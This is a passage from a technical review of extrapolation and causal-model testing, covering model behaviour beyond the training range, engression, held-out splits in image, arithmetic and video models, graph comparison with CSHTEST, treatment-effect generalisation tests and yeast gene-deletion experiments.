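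Assuming that the curve is smooth does not solve the problem when data are finite and noisy. *ANGLE* (2026), which presents a method for predicting angles, uses a theorem about analytic functions, which are functions that a power series describes around every point. If two of them agree exactly on the training support, they agree throughout a connected domain around it. Finite, noisy data cannot establish exact agreement, and *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees* (2026) warns that small discrepancies in the sampled region can grow greatly outside it. For example, two polynomials of degree ten that never differ by more than 0.01 between X = 0 and X = 3 can differ by 295 at X = 4. Two parabolas that are equally close over that range can differ by at most 0.05 at X = 4.

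### What fitted models do past the edge

When the data do not determine the curve, its shape depends on the choice of model. A random forest predicts a constant beyond the training range because it treats every higher input like the highest one in the training data. On the squared curve, it would predict about 9 at both X = 4 and X = 40.

Many neural networks use the ReLU function, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, so their predictions are made up of straight pieces. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that their predictions quickly become straight lines as the inputs move away from the origin and out of the training range. These networks therefore extrapolate straight-line relations well and most others badly. According to *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022), the predictions of networks that use the S-shaped tanh function level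 off at a constant instead.

A network doesn't always behave like its individual units. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) found that a GELU network diverged on both sides, even though GELU itself, a smooth relative of ReLU, is nearly a straight line on one side and nearly zero on the other.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs became less like the training data, networks' predictions often moved towards the best constant guess a model could make without using its inputs. For squared error, that guess is the training mean, which is 3 in the squared example. A network that reverted to it completely would miss by 13 at X = 4, even if it had used the right cause throughout the training range.

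### Using noise to see past the edge

Most regression models add noise after the curve, so that Y = g(X) + noise. Rows with X = 3 then scatter around g(3) and contain no information about g(4). Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, consider the case where the noise comes before the curve:

Y = g(X + noise)

Suppose g is the squared curve and the noise added to X lies between −1 and 1. Rows with X = 3 then have Y values from 4 to 16, and the highest of them show the curve's value near 4. A method that fits only the average of Y at each X discards this information. Engression instead trains a neural network to reproduce the whole distribution of Y at each X.

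With unlimited data, engression provably recovers the curve up to the largest training value of X plus the largest value of the noise. This requires symmetric noise, a smooth curve that keeps rising or keeps falling near the edge of the training range, and data that have the assumed form. Under these conditions, more noise lets the method extrapolate further.

If the noise is added after the curve is applied, the guarantee no longer holds. Shen and Meinshausen analyse a quadratic curve observed at only two values of X, and find that engression fits roughly the straight line through the average outcomes at those values. This is more stable than ordinary regression, which has no unique solution here, but the fitted curve is still wrong.

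They also tested engression on 590 non-overlapping splits of real data. They took 30 pairs of variables from fields such as climate science, biology and public health, cut the predictor at one of five quantiles, and trained on either the lower or the upper part. The table shows how often each method's squared error on the held-out part exceeded the best method's by more than 30%. They chose the settings of the two neural networks by cross-validation inside the training range.

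| Method | Share of splits |
|---|---|
| Engression | 12% |
| Straight-line regression | 34% |
| Ordinary neural network | 41% |
| Forest of decision trees | 62% |

Linear regression often came second, probably because many of the real relationships were close to linear. Engression's error was typically about the same outside the training range as inside it.

This is a good result for prediction, but the experiment also shows that passing the test can reveal little about causes. With one exception, Shen and Meinshausen predicted each variable in a pair from the other. Normally, at most one of these directions runs from cause to effect, so a method that extrapolates well in most of the 59 tasks must often succeed when the predictor is an effect, or when neither variable causes the other.

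### Two thousand image models

In 2021, Schott and colleagues tested whether image models learn mechanisms. They trained more than 2,000 models covering 17 approaches. Some networks learned directly from labelled pictures, some were first pretrained on large photograph collections, and others learned to separate the factors behind a picture with few or no labels. The researchers used about 30% of the pictures for training and the rest for testing. None of the approaches succeeded on every kind of split.

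To see how the models failed, the researchers computed a ratio for each factor outside the training range:

r = |prediction − training mean| / |true value − training mean|

If the average size in training is 4 and a model predicts 6 for an object of size 9, r is (6 − 4)/(9 − 4), or 0.4. Most of the ratios were below 1, so the models had pulled their predictions towards the training mean.

Different models also made similar mistakes. On three of the four datasets, their predictions for out-of-range factors correlated at 0.57 or higher with each other but at −0.48 or lower with the true values. An analyst therefore shouldn't trust an extrapolation just because several models agree on it.

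When only one factor was out of range, the models could still predict the others. This suggests a wrong curve more than a wrong cause. A model that predicted an object's height from its size, for example, would have gotten the height wrong whenever the size was out of range.

The control mentioned earlier is an oracle, because the model received the true factors, only reordered and with some signs flipped. It reached an R² of at least 0.99 on the test data, but it only had to undo the reordering and sign flips, which are linear relations and easy to extrapolate. It did not have to get the factors from the pixels, which was the hard part, so its score does not show that any method could have learned to do that from the training pictures alone.

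Methods designed to separate the factors did worse overall than networks trained directly on the labels. Among these methods, though, the ones that separated the factors more cleanly tended to generalise better (a correlation of 0.63). These results are for image models from 2021, and later models may behave differently.

### Addition with a missing square

A sum depends only on the two numbers added, so a model that receives only those numbers cannot use a wrong cause. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to add two numbers from 0 to 99. On a random split with 70% of the roughly 10,000 sums in training, the model got every test sum right.

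They then held out a square of 441 sums around 50 + 50 and trained on the rest. The training set still had more than 95% of the sums, and every number still appeared in it. GPT-2 was right near the edges of the square but wrong in the middle, where the nearest training sums were furthest away. When they reduced the side of the square from 20 to 10, it got everything right again. Larger squares lowered accuracy, and widening the range of numbers to 500, with a proportionally larger square, did not remove the errors in the middle.

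The researchers conclude that the model relied on similar training cases instead of a general rule. When they trained it to write out the addition digit by digit, its errors fell in different places. It could now do 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48. The second sum requires adding 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, and every sum with that step lay inside the held-out square. The model had learned to combine familiar steps, but it failed where the split had removed one. When a process has several steps, it therefore helps to check whether each step needed in the test occurs in training.

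Hu and colleagues got much better results by putting a short program for addition in the input and training models to quote and follow it line by line. After 100 examples with up to five digits, GPT-3.5 added twelve-digit numbers with over 95% accuracy. The model could therefore apply the rule far outside its training range, but this doesn't show that it could have discovered the rule from sums. The hole in the square also appeared with the larger models Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. All of these models are old, so the results are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

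### Videos of moving balls

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated videos of balls that roll at constant speed, collide or fall. Each model saw the first three frames of a video and generated the rest, and the researchers compared the balls' speeds with those in the simulator. For constant-speed motion, a large model trained on 3 million videos had an error of 0.012 when the balls' sizes and speeds were within the training range, close to the 0.010 error from measuring speeds in the true videos. Outside that range, its error was 0.427, and larger models and more training videos did not reliably reduce it.

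Gaps inside the training range gave mixed results. When training included only speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, balls that started between those speeds sped up or slowed down to resemble the training videos. With a narrower gap, the model usually kept the right speed. In the collision videos, it did well on missing speed combinations surrounded by training data, but badly on combinations outside the training region.

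The same study also contains a clear case of a model relying on a wrong cause rather than extending a curve badly. The researchers trained a model on videos in which, for instance, every ball was red and every square was blue, and then showed it a blue ball. The ball turned into a square right after the frames the model was given. In 1,400 tests of this kind, the model always followed colour rather than shape. No training video had shown a blue ball or a red square, so colour predicted an object's later shape as well as its earlier shape did.

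New combinations of familiar objects were easier. In another experiment, each video contained four of eight object types, and 10 of the 70 possible combinations were reserved for testing. With 6 combinations in training, people judged 67% of the generated test videos physically implausible. This fell to 18% with 30 combinations and 10% with 60. The number of training videos grew with the number of combinations, so the improvement may not come from variety alone.

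Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling alone is not enough for a video model to discover physical laws. They trained their models from scratch on simple scenes, and the largest had 456 million parameters, so the conclusion may not extend to much larger models. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Google's Veo-3, when prompted for a basketball bouncing down stairs, can produce motion that is consistent with gravity and conserves momentum. This isn't a test on a held-out region, since similar scenes may have been in the training data. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current video models capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour but do not enforce the laws.

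### Finding out which one failed

When a model fails a split, the analyst can add the split variable to its predictors and refit. The predictors then have the same relation to the target on both sides of the split, so any remaining failure comes from a curve with the wrong shape or from a lack of data. In the earlier chain, where X causes Y and Y causes Z, adding X to the Z-only model lowers its mean squared error on the top quarter of X from 1.01 to 0.50, the same as on a random split. The Z-only model therefore failed because it lacked the information in X, not because its curve had the wrong shape. This check cannot distinguish reliance on a symptom from a missing cause, and it doesn't apply to a split on the target.

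Training errors also help distinguish a wrong cause from a wrong curve. In the chain, the Z-only model's errors rise with X by 0.39 per unit even inside the training range, and no function of Z would remove this trend. A curve that is too simple also leaves a pattern in the errors, but a more flexible function of the same predictors removes it. If the errors show no pattern inside the training range and the model fails only beyond it, a wrong curve is the more likely explanation.

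Training the same network several times from different random starts can show whether the data determined the curve. When Shen and Meinshausen did this with air-quality readings, the ordinary networks' predictions agreed inside the training range but differed widely beyond it. Even if the predictions agree beyond that range, they may all be wrong, as the image models' were.

### Controls to run with the split

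A positive control is a case that should succeed if the test is fair, such as the oracle in the image benchmark or the parabola in the squared example. Without such a case, the analyst can train the same model on rows from both sides of the split and test it on fresh rows from the held-out region. In the squared example, a straight line trained on X from 0 to 4 still has a typical error of 1.32 between 3 and 4, because one straight line cannot follow the curve over the whole range. If the positive control fails, the analyst can't use the split to judge the causes.

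Simple baselines show how much of a model's score can be reached without learning anything about the mechanism. Useful baselines are predicting the training mean, copying the outcome of the nearest training row, and fitting a straight line. If a complex model scores no better than the straight line, it may have succeeded only because the relation is nearly straight.

Holding out a gap inside the range, as wide as the region beyond the edge, shows whether the model can at least interpolate. In the squared example, if rows with X between 1 and 2 are missing, joining the training points on either side with a straight line gives a typical error of 0.18 in the gap. Continuing in a straight line from X = 3 gives 0.45 between 3 and 4. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) points out that flexible methods also struggle inside the support where data are sparse, so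 a model that fails in the gap may still use the right cause. A model that uses the wrong cause can also pass. With the middle quarter of X missing, the Z-only model in the chain has a mean squared error of 0.58, which is lower than on a random split.

The most flexible control is a simulation with a known mechanism. The analyst keeps the real predictors and the real split but replaces the target with one computed from the suspected causes, plus noise. If a model given those causes fails on the simulated target, its failure on the real target is little evidence against them. The analyst can also simulate a target that the suspected symptom tracks in the training set but not in the test set, to check that a model that relies on the symptom would fail on the test set.

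Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that such simulations are essential for evaluating causal methods, because the true causal answer is rarely known for real data. They also warn that researchers tend to design simulations that suit their own method, and can include only the features they know how to model. Results can also depend on the random seed. They examined RealCause, a tool that produces test datasets by fitting a generative model to real data. With the seed from the original experiment, its estimate of a treatment effect of 4.02 was off by 0.17. Over 20 seeds, the average error was 0.38 and the largest was 1.77.

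An analyst should simulate several curves, such as ones that stay straight, level off or steepen beyond the range of the training data, and repeat each simulation with many random seeds. If the model fails only when the curve steepens, the analyst needs outside knowledge, such as a physical law or a few measurements from beyond that range, to decide whether the real curve steepens there.

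## Comparing causal graphs by their error on the held-out side

Researchers often have two or more plausible causal graphs and no experiment to decide between them. They can build a model from each graph, train the models on one side of a non-overlapping split, and keep the graph whose model predicts the held-out side best. This comparison can detect a missing arrow but usually not an extra one, and the direction an arrow appears to point can depend on which variable is used to split the data.

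### Setting up the comparison

1. Write down the rival graphs, the split variables and the thresholds before fitting any model.
2. Choose each model's settings using only training rows, and try the same number of settings for every graph.
3. For each deliberate split, add a random split with the same number of training and test rows.
4. Repeat over every column, both tails and several random seeds. Average the seeds within each split.
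5. Count how many splits each graph wins, and report how large the differences are.

Most of these rules are old. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers from 1981 to 2024, mostly about language processing. Recurring complaints include researchers tuning on their test data, rankings that depend on the split, and significance tests that wrongly assume independent data. The review also notes that a score alone can hide how much tuning was done. A graph may score better only because its model was tuned more.

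Tuning on validation rows drawn at random from the training side favours settings that interpolate well, but these may not extrapolate well. If the held-out side is the top quarter of a column's values, the analyst can choose settings by validating on the quarter just below it, then retrain on all the training rows.

Each split is one unit of evidence about the graph, however many rows it holds out. A model whose curve bends the wrong way past the threshold will be wrong on all 250 held-out rows for the same reason, so those rows are closer to one observation than to 250. Extra seeds don't add evidence about the graph either, because they only show how much the result depends on the training run.

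Suppose a dataset has 8 columns and the analyst holds out each tail of each column in turn, which gives 16 splits. If the two graphs were equally good and the splits independent, each graph would have a 50% chance of having the lower held-out error on any given split. The two-sided sign-test p-value is then 0.077 if one graph has the lower error on 12 of the 16 splits, and 0.021 if it does on 13.

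Both figures overstate the evidence because the splits share rows. With a quarter of the rows held out each time, splits on two unrelated columns have three quarters of their training rows in common. If the same graph always won on both tails of a column, 12 wins out of 16 would amount to 6 out of 8, and the p-value would be 0.29. Simulation gives a more accurate figure. The analyst fits the losing graph to the data, generates many datasets from it, runs all 16 splits on each, and counts how often the other graph wins at least as many splits as it did on the real data.

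### Turning a graph into a network

Jiang and colleagues presented the most direct version of this idea, a method called CSHTEST, at a 2022 workshop. An earlier version of their paper, *Hypothesis Testing using Causal and Causal Variational Generative Models* (2022), has further results on the same datasets.

The analyst supplies a graph without any formulas. Each variable gets its own small neural network, which tries to reproduce that variable from its parents in the graph:

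x̂ᵢ = ηᵢ(Sᵢ ∘ x)

Here x is a row of data, ηᵢ is the network for variable i, and Sᵢ is a mask with a 1 for each parent of i and a 0 for every other variable. The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the network receives a zero for every variable that isn't a parent. A variable without parents, called a root, has a 1 for itself in its mask, so its network only has to copy its input. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ over all the variables.

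Jiang and colleagues split the data at the 25% or 75% quantile of one column and train on the larger side. They repeat the training from several random starts and prefer the graph with the lower average loss on the held-out side.

How far a graph is from the true one is measured by structural Hamming distance, the number of arrows that must be added or removed to make them match. A leaky graph has at least one arrow that isn't in the true graph, and a lossy graph is missing at least one that is. A graph with one extra arrow and one missing arrow is at distance 2, even though it has the right number of arrows.

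### The pendulum

Their main test uses simulated data on a pendulum and its shadow. The pendulum's angle and the sun's position vary independently, and together they determine the shadow's width and position through trigonometric formulas. The true graph therefore has four arrows, one from each cause to each shadow measurement.

The researchers first compared a plain network with one that used the true graph as its mask. The table gives their test losses.

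| Model | Random split | Top quarter of angles held out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.02 | 10.27 |
| Network masked by the true graph | 0.03 | 0.26 |

The plain network does slightly better on the random split, but the masked network does much better on the deliberate one. This doesn't show that the plain network used a wrong cause. If it received all four columns, as the reconstruction task suggests, it could have scored perfectly on both sides by copying them. But the angle, the sun and the shadow are so closely related that many combinations of the columns reproduce the angle on the training side, and these combinations can give different values on the held-out side. With the mask, the network that reconstructs the angle receives only the angle as input.

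Using the true graph does not guarantee a low held-out loss either. A variational version of the masked model, which can also generate new data, had a held-out loss of 38.62 with the true graph, worse than the plain network's 10.27.

The appendix gives a variance of 22.6 alongside the average loss of 0.26. This is presumably a misprint, which makes it hard to tell how stable the average is. Losses can't be negative, so a variance that large would require more than 300 runs, nearly all with a loss close to zero.

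Jiang and colleagues then compared masks from three different graphs:

| Graph | Training loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| True graph | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| One arrow too many | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| One arrow missing | 0.522 | 19.277 |

They conclude that the true graph would be the natural choice. It clearly beats the lossy graph, but it leads the leaky one by only 0.008. The true graph's held-out loss had a variance of 0.0006 between runs, so its standard deviation was about 0.025, or about three times the lead.

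The workshop version compared six graphs on two splits, one by the sun's position and one by the shadow's. The method rejected all three graphs that lacked a true arrow, but not the two that only had extra arrows. Removing a second true arrow made no clear difference. On the sun split, the average loss was 13.5 with one arrow missing and 13.3 with two, with standard deviations of about 1. Adding a wrong arrow to a graph that lacked a true one lowered the loss to 11.7, perhaps because the wrong arrow carried some of the missing information. The held-out loss therefore doesn't measure how far a graph is from the true one.

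### Simulated graphs

To test the method more widely, Jiang and colleagues simulated linear systems with four variables and four arrows, or five of each. They drew ten true graphs of each size and made five altered graphs at each Hamming distance from 1 to 4. They trained each model on 100 rows, with or without noise, and split the data on each variable in turn, holding out the top quarter. They summarise the results in tables of probabilities that compare graphs at different distances.

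Such tables can make the method look better at judging distance than it is. With four variables, a graph without loops has at most six arrows, so an analyst can add only two to a true graph that has four. Every altered graph at distance 3 or 4 must therefore lack a true arrow, and a method that detected only missing arrows would still reliably reject these graphs. Reporting leaky and lossy graphs separately would be more informative. The hundreds of comparisons also come from only ten true graphs of each size, and all the experiments used a single random seed.

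### Why an extra arrow costs so little

Given its true parents, a variable is independent of everything except its own effects. Adding an arrow to the true graph without creating a loop can't make one of those effects a parent, so the new parent carries no information that the true parents don't already provide. With enough data, the network learns to ignore it. A split only selects rows and changes no mechanism, so it creates no data in which relying on the extra input would cause large errors. With unlimited data, the graph with the extra arrow has the same held-out error as the true graph.

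With limited data, the extra input slightly increases the test error. In a linear regression trained on 100 rows, one useless predictor raises the expected squared error on a random split by about 1% of the noise variance. If the analyst holds out the top quarter of that predictor, the increase is about 6%, because the model extends any false slope into a range where it had no training data. The best way to test a doubtful arrow is therefore to split on the variable it comes from. But if the 100 training rows are three quarters of the dataset, only 33 rows remain for testing, too few to detect either increase reliably.

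The plain network in effect has a mask that lets every column feed every output, and it failed badly on the pendulum. A mask with only a few extra arrows is much harder to detect.

The training losses suggest that a random split would have ranked the pendulum graphs in the same order. They were 0.010, 0.016 and 0.522, the same order as on the held-out side. The lossy graph's loss was about 50 times the true graph's on the training side and about 1,900 times on the held-out side. The deliberate split makes the failure easier to notice, but an ordinary test set should have revealed it too.

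### How the split variable picks the direction

The earlier chain, in which X causes Y and Y causes Z, shows what happens when graphs disagree about the direction of an arrow. The table gives the masked model's loss for five graphs, assuming linear networks, plenty of data and columns scaled to variance 1.

| Graph | Random split | Top quarter of X | Top quarter of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z (true) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.87 |
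| True graph plus X → Z | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.87 |
| True graph without X → Y | 1.33 | 2.39 | 3.27 |
| Z → Y → X | 0.83 | 1.95 | 0.83 |
| X → Y ← Z | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

(In the graph without X → Y, the network for Y receives no input and predicts the training average.)

On every split, including the random one, the leaky graph ties with the true graph and the lossy graph does worse than both. This is the same pattern as with the pendulum.

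The true chain and its reverse have equal error on the random split. On the other splits, each chain has the lower error when the analyst holds out high values of its own root, which is X for the true chain and Z for the reversed one. This is because selecting on a graph's root leaves every equation in the graph unchanged, provided the graph is otherwise consistent with the data. An analyst who splits on the variable they believe comes first will therefore find support for that belief, whether they chose X or Z.

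Scaling also affects the loss. In the original units, where the variances of X, Y and Z are 1, 2 and 3, the random split gives a loss of 2.00 for the true chain and 1.17 for the reversed one.

The graph X → Y ← Z has the lowest loss in the table, even though one of its arrows points the wrong way. This is partly because X and Z are both roots in this graph, so their networks only copy their input. For the same reason, a graph with no arrows would have a loss of zero. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem in the six-graph comparison by using the same two roots throughout. When the rival graphs have different roots, the analyst should score only the variables that both graphs treat as effects. The analyst can also use a likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the data, because the model then has to account for the spread of each root too.

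Even if we measure error only on Y, the wrong graph does better on all three splits, because a cause and a symptom together predict Y better than the cause alone. Holding out high values of Q, the other cause of Z in the earlier example, reverses this ranking. We can therefore use a deliberate split to reject a graph that does better on a random split, but only if the dataset records a suitable variable to split on.

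Counting wins across all the columns therefore fairly summarizes which graph predicts better, but it doesn't establish which graph is true. Before running the splits, the analyst should work out which splits each graph ought to win if it were correct.

### Two graphs for trauma patients

Jiang and colleagues also applied the method to data from real patients with head injuries from ground-level falls. The variables were a coma score, diastolic blood pressure, whether the patient had other illnesses, age, and whether the doctors decided to operate. The true graph is unknown, so the researchers proposed two candidates, H1 and H2. H2 includes a path from age to other illnesses.

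The table gives test losses from the masked networks, along with those of a plain network that the researchers reported alongside each graph.

| Split | H1 | H2 | Plain network, reported with H1 | Plain network, reported with H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Highest quarter of blood pressures held out | 0.04 | 0.03 | 7.16 | 1.02 |
| Lowest quarter of coma scores held out | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 1.63 |

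The random split doesn't distinguish between the graphs. The blood-pressure split favours H2, which the earlier version of the paper takes as a sign that H2 is probably the better causal model. But the coma-score split favours H1, and by a wider margin. Each graph wins one split, so the two splits give no reason to choose either graph. Even if H2 had won both, the sign test would have given a p-value of 0.5.

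Random starting points don't explain the disagreement, because the losses varied so little between runs that both differences are several standard deviations in size. This small variation only shows that retraining on the same patients gives nearly the same losses. Training on a different sample of patients might change them more.

The plain network uses neither graph, so its loss on a given split should be about the same in both columns. On the blood-pressure split, however, it was 7.16 in one column and 1.02 in the other. Whatever its cause, this difference also makes a gap of 0.01 between the two graphs hard to trust.

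### An appendix table with repeated results

The masks fill the networks' inputs with zeros, which makes the networks harder to train. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. PSGD had a lower final loss than AdaBelief in 171 of 176 test cases.

In the table of selected results, the random split and all four deliberate splits have exactly the same average loss and variance for each combination of model, noise level and graph. With noisy data and the true graph, for example, PSGD's loss is 0.15 with a variance of 0.00000674 in all five lines. Networks trained on different rows would not agree so closely. The paper does not explain this. The most likely explanations are that the program never applied the deliberate splits in this experiment, or that it copied one result into every line when building the table.

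Of the 176 cases, 32 use random splits and 144 use deliberate ones. If the repetition occurs in all of them, the experiment has only 32 distinct results, and none is evidence about deliberate splits. The pendulum and trauma results don't have this problem, because their losses differ between splits.

If the table's losses are at least correct for random splits, the choice of optimiser matters about as much as the choice of graph. On the same noisy data, AdaBelief's loss was 0.17 with the true graph and 0.20 with a graph at distance 1, while PSGD's losses were 0.15 and 0.16. An analyst who trained the true graph with AdaBelief and the wrong one with PSGD would have picked the wrong graph. For the variational model, the wrong graph had the lower loss with either optimiser. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that network size and settings may also affect the method's results.

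### Other ways to test a graph

Nobody seems to have developed CSHTEST further, but researchers have worked on several other ways to test graphs, including some that address its weaknesses.

One remedy for extra arrows is to charge for them. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, subtracts a penalty from the log-likelihood:

BIC = log-likelihood − ½ log(n) × F

where n is the number of rows and F the number of free parameters. With 100 rows, an extra arrow that adds one parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 2.3. In a linear model, a useless arrow does so only about 3% of the time.

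Chobtham and Constantinou (2023), in *Tuning structure learning algorithms with out-of-sample and resampling strategies*, combine a penalty with test data. They draw ten random pairs of training and test sets, learn a graph from each training set, score it on the matching test set, and choose the settings with the best average score. One setting is γ, the strength of an additional penalty in their extended version of BIC. On 10,000 rows from ALARM, a synthetic benchmark, the average score was best at γ = 3. The graph learned with that setting had an F1 score 11.6% higher than the graph learned with ordinary BIC. F1 accounts for both missing and extra arrows.

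A complexity penalty doesn't determine which way the arrows point. BIC, for example, gives the same score to any two graphs that imply the same independences, such as the true chain and its reverse.

Schkoda, Faller and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out*, hold out the relation between two variables instead of a set of rows. Their procedure tests an algorithm that learns graphs from data:

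1. Pick two variables, such as X and Z in the chain.
2. Run the algorithm once without Z and once without X, so that it never receives the two together.
3. Combine the two resulting graphs to predict how X and Z are related.
4. Compare the prediction with the actual relation, which is in the full dataset.
5. Repeat for other pairs and average the errors.

If the algorithm returns X → Y → Z, then X and Z should be related only through Y. Their predicted correlation is the product of the other two, 0.71 × 0.82 = 0.58, which matches the actual correlation. If it returns X → Y ← Z, which had the lowest reconstruction loss of the five graphs, then X and Z should be unrelated, but their actual correlation is 0.58.

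The prediction depends on the causal assumptions, since Schkoda and colleagues prove that the two partial datasets alone don't determine even the sign of the missing correlation. They also compare each error with that of a baseline that ignores the arrows and assumes the two variables are unrelated after accounting for the others. This gives the analyst a standard for deciding when an error is too large.

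In simulations with two graph-learning algorithms, the error rose with the number of mistakes in the learned graphs. But the general version of the method makes predictions for a pair of variables only if it can rule out an arrow between them. Extra arrows should therefore reduce the number of pairs it can test more than they raise the error. For one of the algorithms, the method could not test any pairs in 23% of the simulated datasets.

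An analyst can also directly test the independences that a graph implies, without holding out any data. *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (Jeong, Ejaz and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this when some variables are hidden. In the chain example, these tests would reject both the lossy graph and X → Y ← Z. They would not reject the leaky graph, because adding an arrow only removes independences, leaving fewer to test.

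### Treatment effects

Held-out error is an even weaker guide when a graph or model is meant to estimate the effect of a treatment, not just predict an outcome. The dataset contains each patient's outcome either with the treatment or without it, never both, so the true effect is missing from the held-out rows too.

A model can predict outcomes well and still be wrong about the effect of a treatment. Suppose a treatment raises a test score by 1 point, half the patients receive it, and scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 5. The correct model has a mean squared error of 25. A model that ignores the treatment has an error of 25.25, which is only 1% higher, even though it estimates the effect as zero.

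de Vassimon Manela, Yang and Evans (2024), in *Testing Generalizability in Causal Inference*, get around this with semi-synthetic data, which combine real patients with simulated outcomes. The test starts with a training group and a test group whose patients differ:

1. Fit a model of the outcome to the test group. The researchers build it around the average outcome under each treatment, so they know the true average effect exactly.
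2. Use the same model to simulate outcomes for patients like those in the training group.
3. Train the method under examination on the simulated training group, and use it to estimate the average effect in the test group.
4. Repeat with fresh simulated data, for example 200 times, and use a *t*-test to compare the estimates with the true effect. A small p-value means that the method failed to generalise.

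The evaluation used data from a 1980s randomised experiment on how home visits affected infants' cognitive test scores. The data cover 747 infants and 25 background variables. Multiplying one variable by 1.5 in the test group created a shift. The table shows how often each method avoided rejection at the 5% level over 50 simulated trials. A method that generalised perfectly would avoid rejection about 95% of the time.

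| Method | Treatment assigned at random | Treatment depends on background |
|---|---|---|
| TARNet, a neural network for treatment effects | 0% | 0% |
| Causal forest | 12% | 6% |
| BART (sums of decision trees), one model | 12% | 8% |
| BART, separate models for treated and untreated | 12% | 6% |
| Engression, one model | 18% | 6% |
| Engression, separate models | 24% | 8% |

Engression, the method that models noise as added before the curve is applied, did best when treatment was random, but it still failed in most trials. Comparing errors alone would have shown which method did best without showing that none of them was reliable. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues therefore recommend discarding the methods that fail the test before comparing the errors of the rest.

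The p-value also depends on how many times the analyst repeats the simulation. Suppose a method's estimates are off by 0.05 on average and vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. The p-value is about 0.24 after 50 repetitions, 0.02 after 200 and three in a million after 800, though the method is equally accurate in each case. More training data can also lower the p-value, because a constant bias is easier to detect when the estimates vary less. This may partly explain why two methods did worse on the test once their training sets exceeded 100 rows. The researchers suggest overfitting as a possible cause. As an extension, they mention equivalence testing, which would check whether the bias exceeds a tolerable size.

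Passing the test doesn't prove that the estimated effects are right for individual patients. If a drug helps men by 4 points and women by 0, a model that reverses these effects still gets the average right in a group with equal numbers of men and women. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues argue that such exact cancellation is extremely unlikely, but acknowledge that ruling it out in a finite sample takes a stronger assumption.

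The test must change to work on a non-overlapping split, because the method assumes that every background value in the training group also falls within the test group's range. An analyst could fit the outcome model to the full dataset, train on one side of the split, and estimate the average effect over everyone. That average would include patients like those in the training data, which could partly hide a failure on the held-out side.

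The test can't choose between causal graphs. It assumes that no hidden factor influences both treatment and outcome, and it simulates both groups with the same outcome mechanism. If the real data violate either assumption, a method that recovers the simulated effect perfectly can still get the real one wrong.

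## Holding out whole experiments, with gene perturbations as the case

If a dataset contains interventions, an analyst can hold out whole experiments, training a model on some interventions and testing its predictions for others. Splitting by a cause, a symptom or a cluster only selects rows, but in each of these test cases someone has changed a mechanism and measured the outcome. The test can therefore expose a model that relies on a symptom, even if no selection of ordinary rows would have.

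### What an experiment can reveal

Suppose X causes Y, Y causes Z, and the three linear models have learned their rules from ordinary data. One experimenter then raises X by 3 units from outside, and another raises Z by 3. The table gives the average change in Y and the change each model predicts from the new values of X and Z.

| Experiment | Actual change in Y | X only | Z only | X and Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
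| X raised by 3 (which also raises Z by 3) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Z raised by 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

Earlier, showing that the model that uses both X and Z is wrong required a split on Q, another cause of Z. The experiment on Z shows this without a split on Q, because the model predicts that Y will rise by 1.5, but Y doesn't change.

The experiment on X doesn't expose a model that mixes causes with effects. If experimenters intervene only on causes, such a model can get every answer right. How much a held-out experiment shows therefore depends on which experiments they chose to do.

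### Deleting and disturbing genes

A gene is a stretch of DNA. When a gene is active, the cell copies it into RNA, and the amount of this RNA is the gene's expression level. Some genes control the expression of others. If the expression levels of two genes are correlated, either gene may control the other, or a third gene may control both.

To learn how one gene affects others, biologists interfere with it and measure the expression of the rest. They can delete the gene, or use CRISPR tools to turn its activity down or up. They call any such intervention a perturbation. In a Perturb-seq screen, they apply many perturbations to a pool of cells and then measure expression in each cell separately. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* uses two such screens, with 1,092 and 1,543 perturbations and over 170,000 cells each.

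Even large screens cover few of the possible experiments. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, so there are about 18 million pairs to delete, and biologists would like a model to predict which are worth trying. To test such a model, an analyst holds out every measurement from some perturbations. The analyst can pick these perturbations at random and still get a non-overlapping split, because the training data includes no perturbations of the held-out genes.

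### Six correct predictions out of eight

Patrick Kemmeren and colleagues published the best-known test case in 2014. They measured the expression of 6,170 yeast genes in 1,479 strains, each of which lacked a different gene, and in samples of unaltered yeast. Peters and colleagues used the data to test their search for invariant predictors, which they call invariant causal prediction. They proceeded as follows:

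1. Divide the 1,479 deletions into three equal groups.
2. Train on the unaltered yeast as one environment and two groups of deletions as the other, leaving out any strain that lacks the target gene itself.
3. Predict which other genes would respond to the deletions in the third group.
4. Count a prediction as correct if the deletion moved the other gene's expression into the top or bottom 1% of its values in unaltered yeast.

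About 9.2% of the checkable pairs met this standard. The method returned eight pairs, of which six were correct. Random guessing would do that well about once in 70,000 attempts. Each rival method, including simple correlation and two methods that learn causal graphs, got only one or two of its eight top-ranked pairs right. The result was somewhat sensitive to the settings, since a looser requirement on model fit gave 9 correct pairs out of 21.

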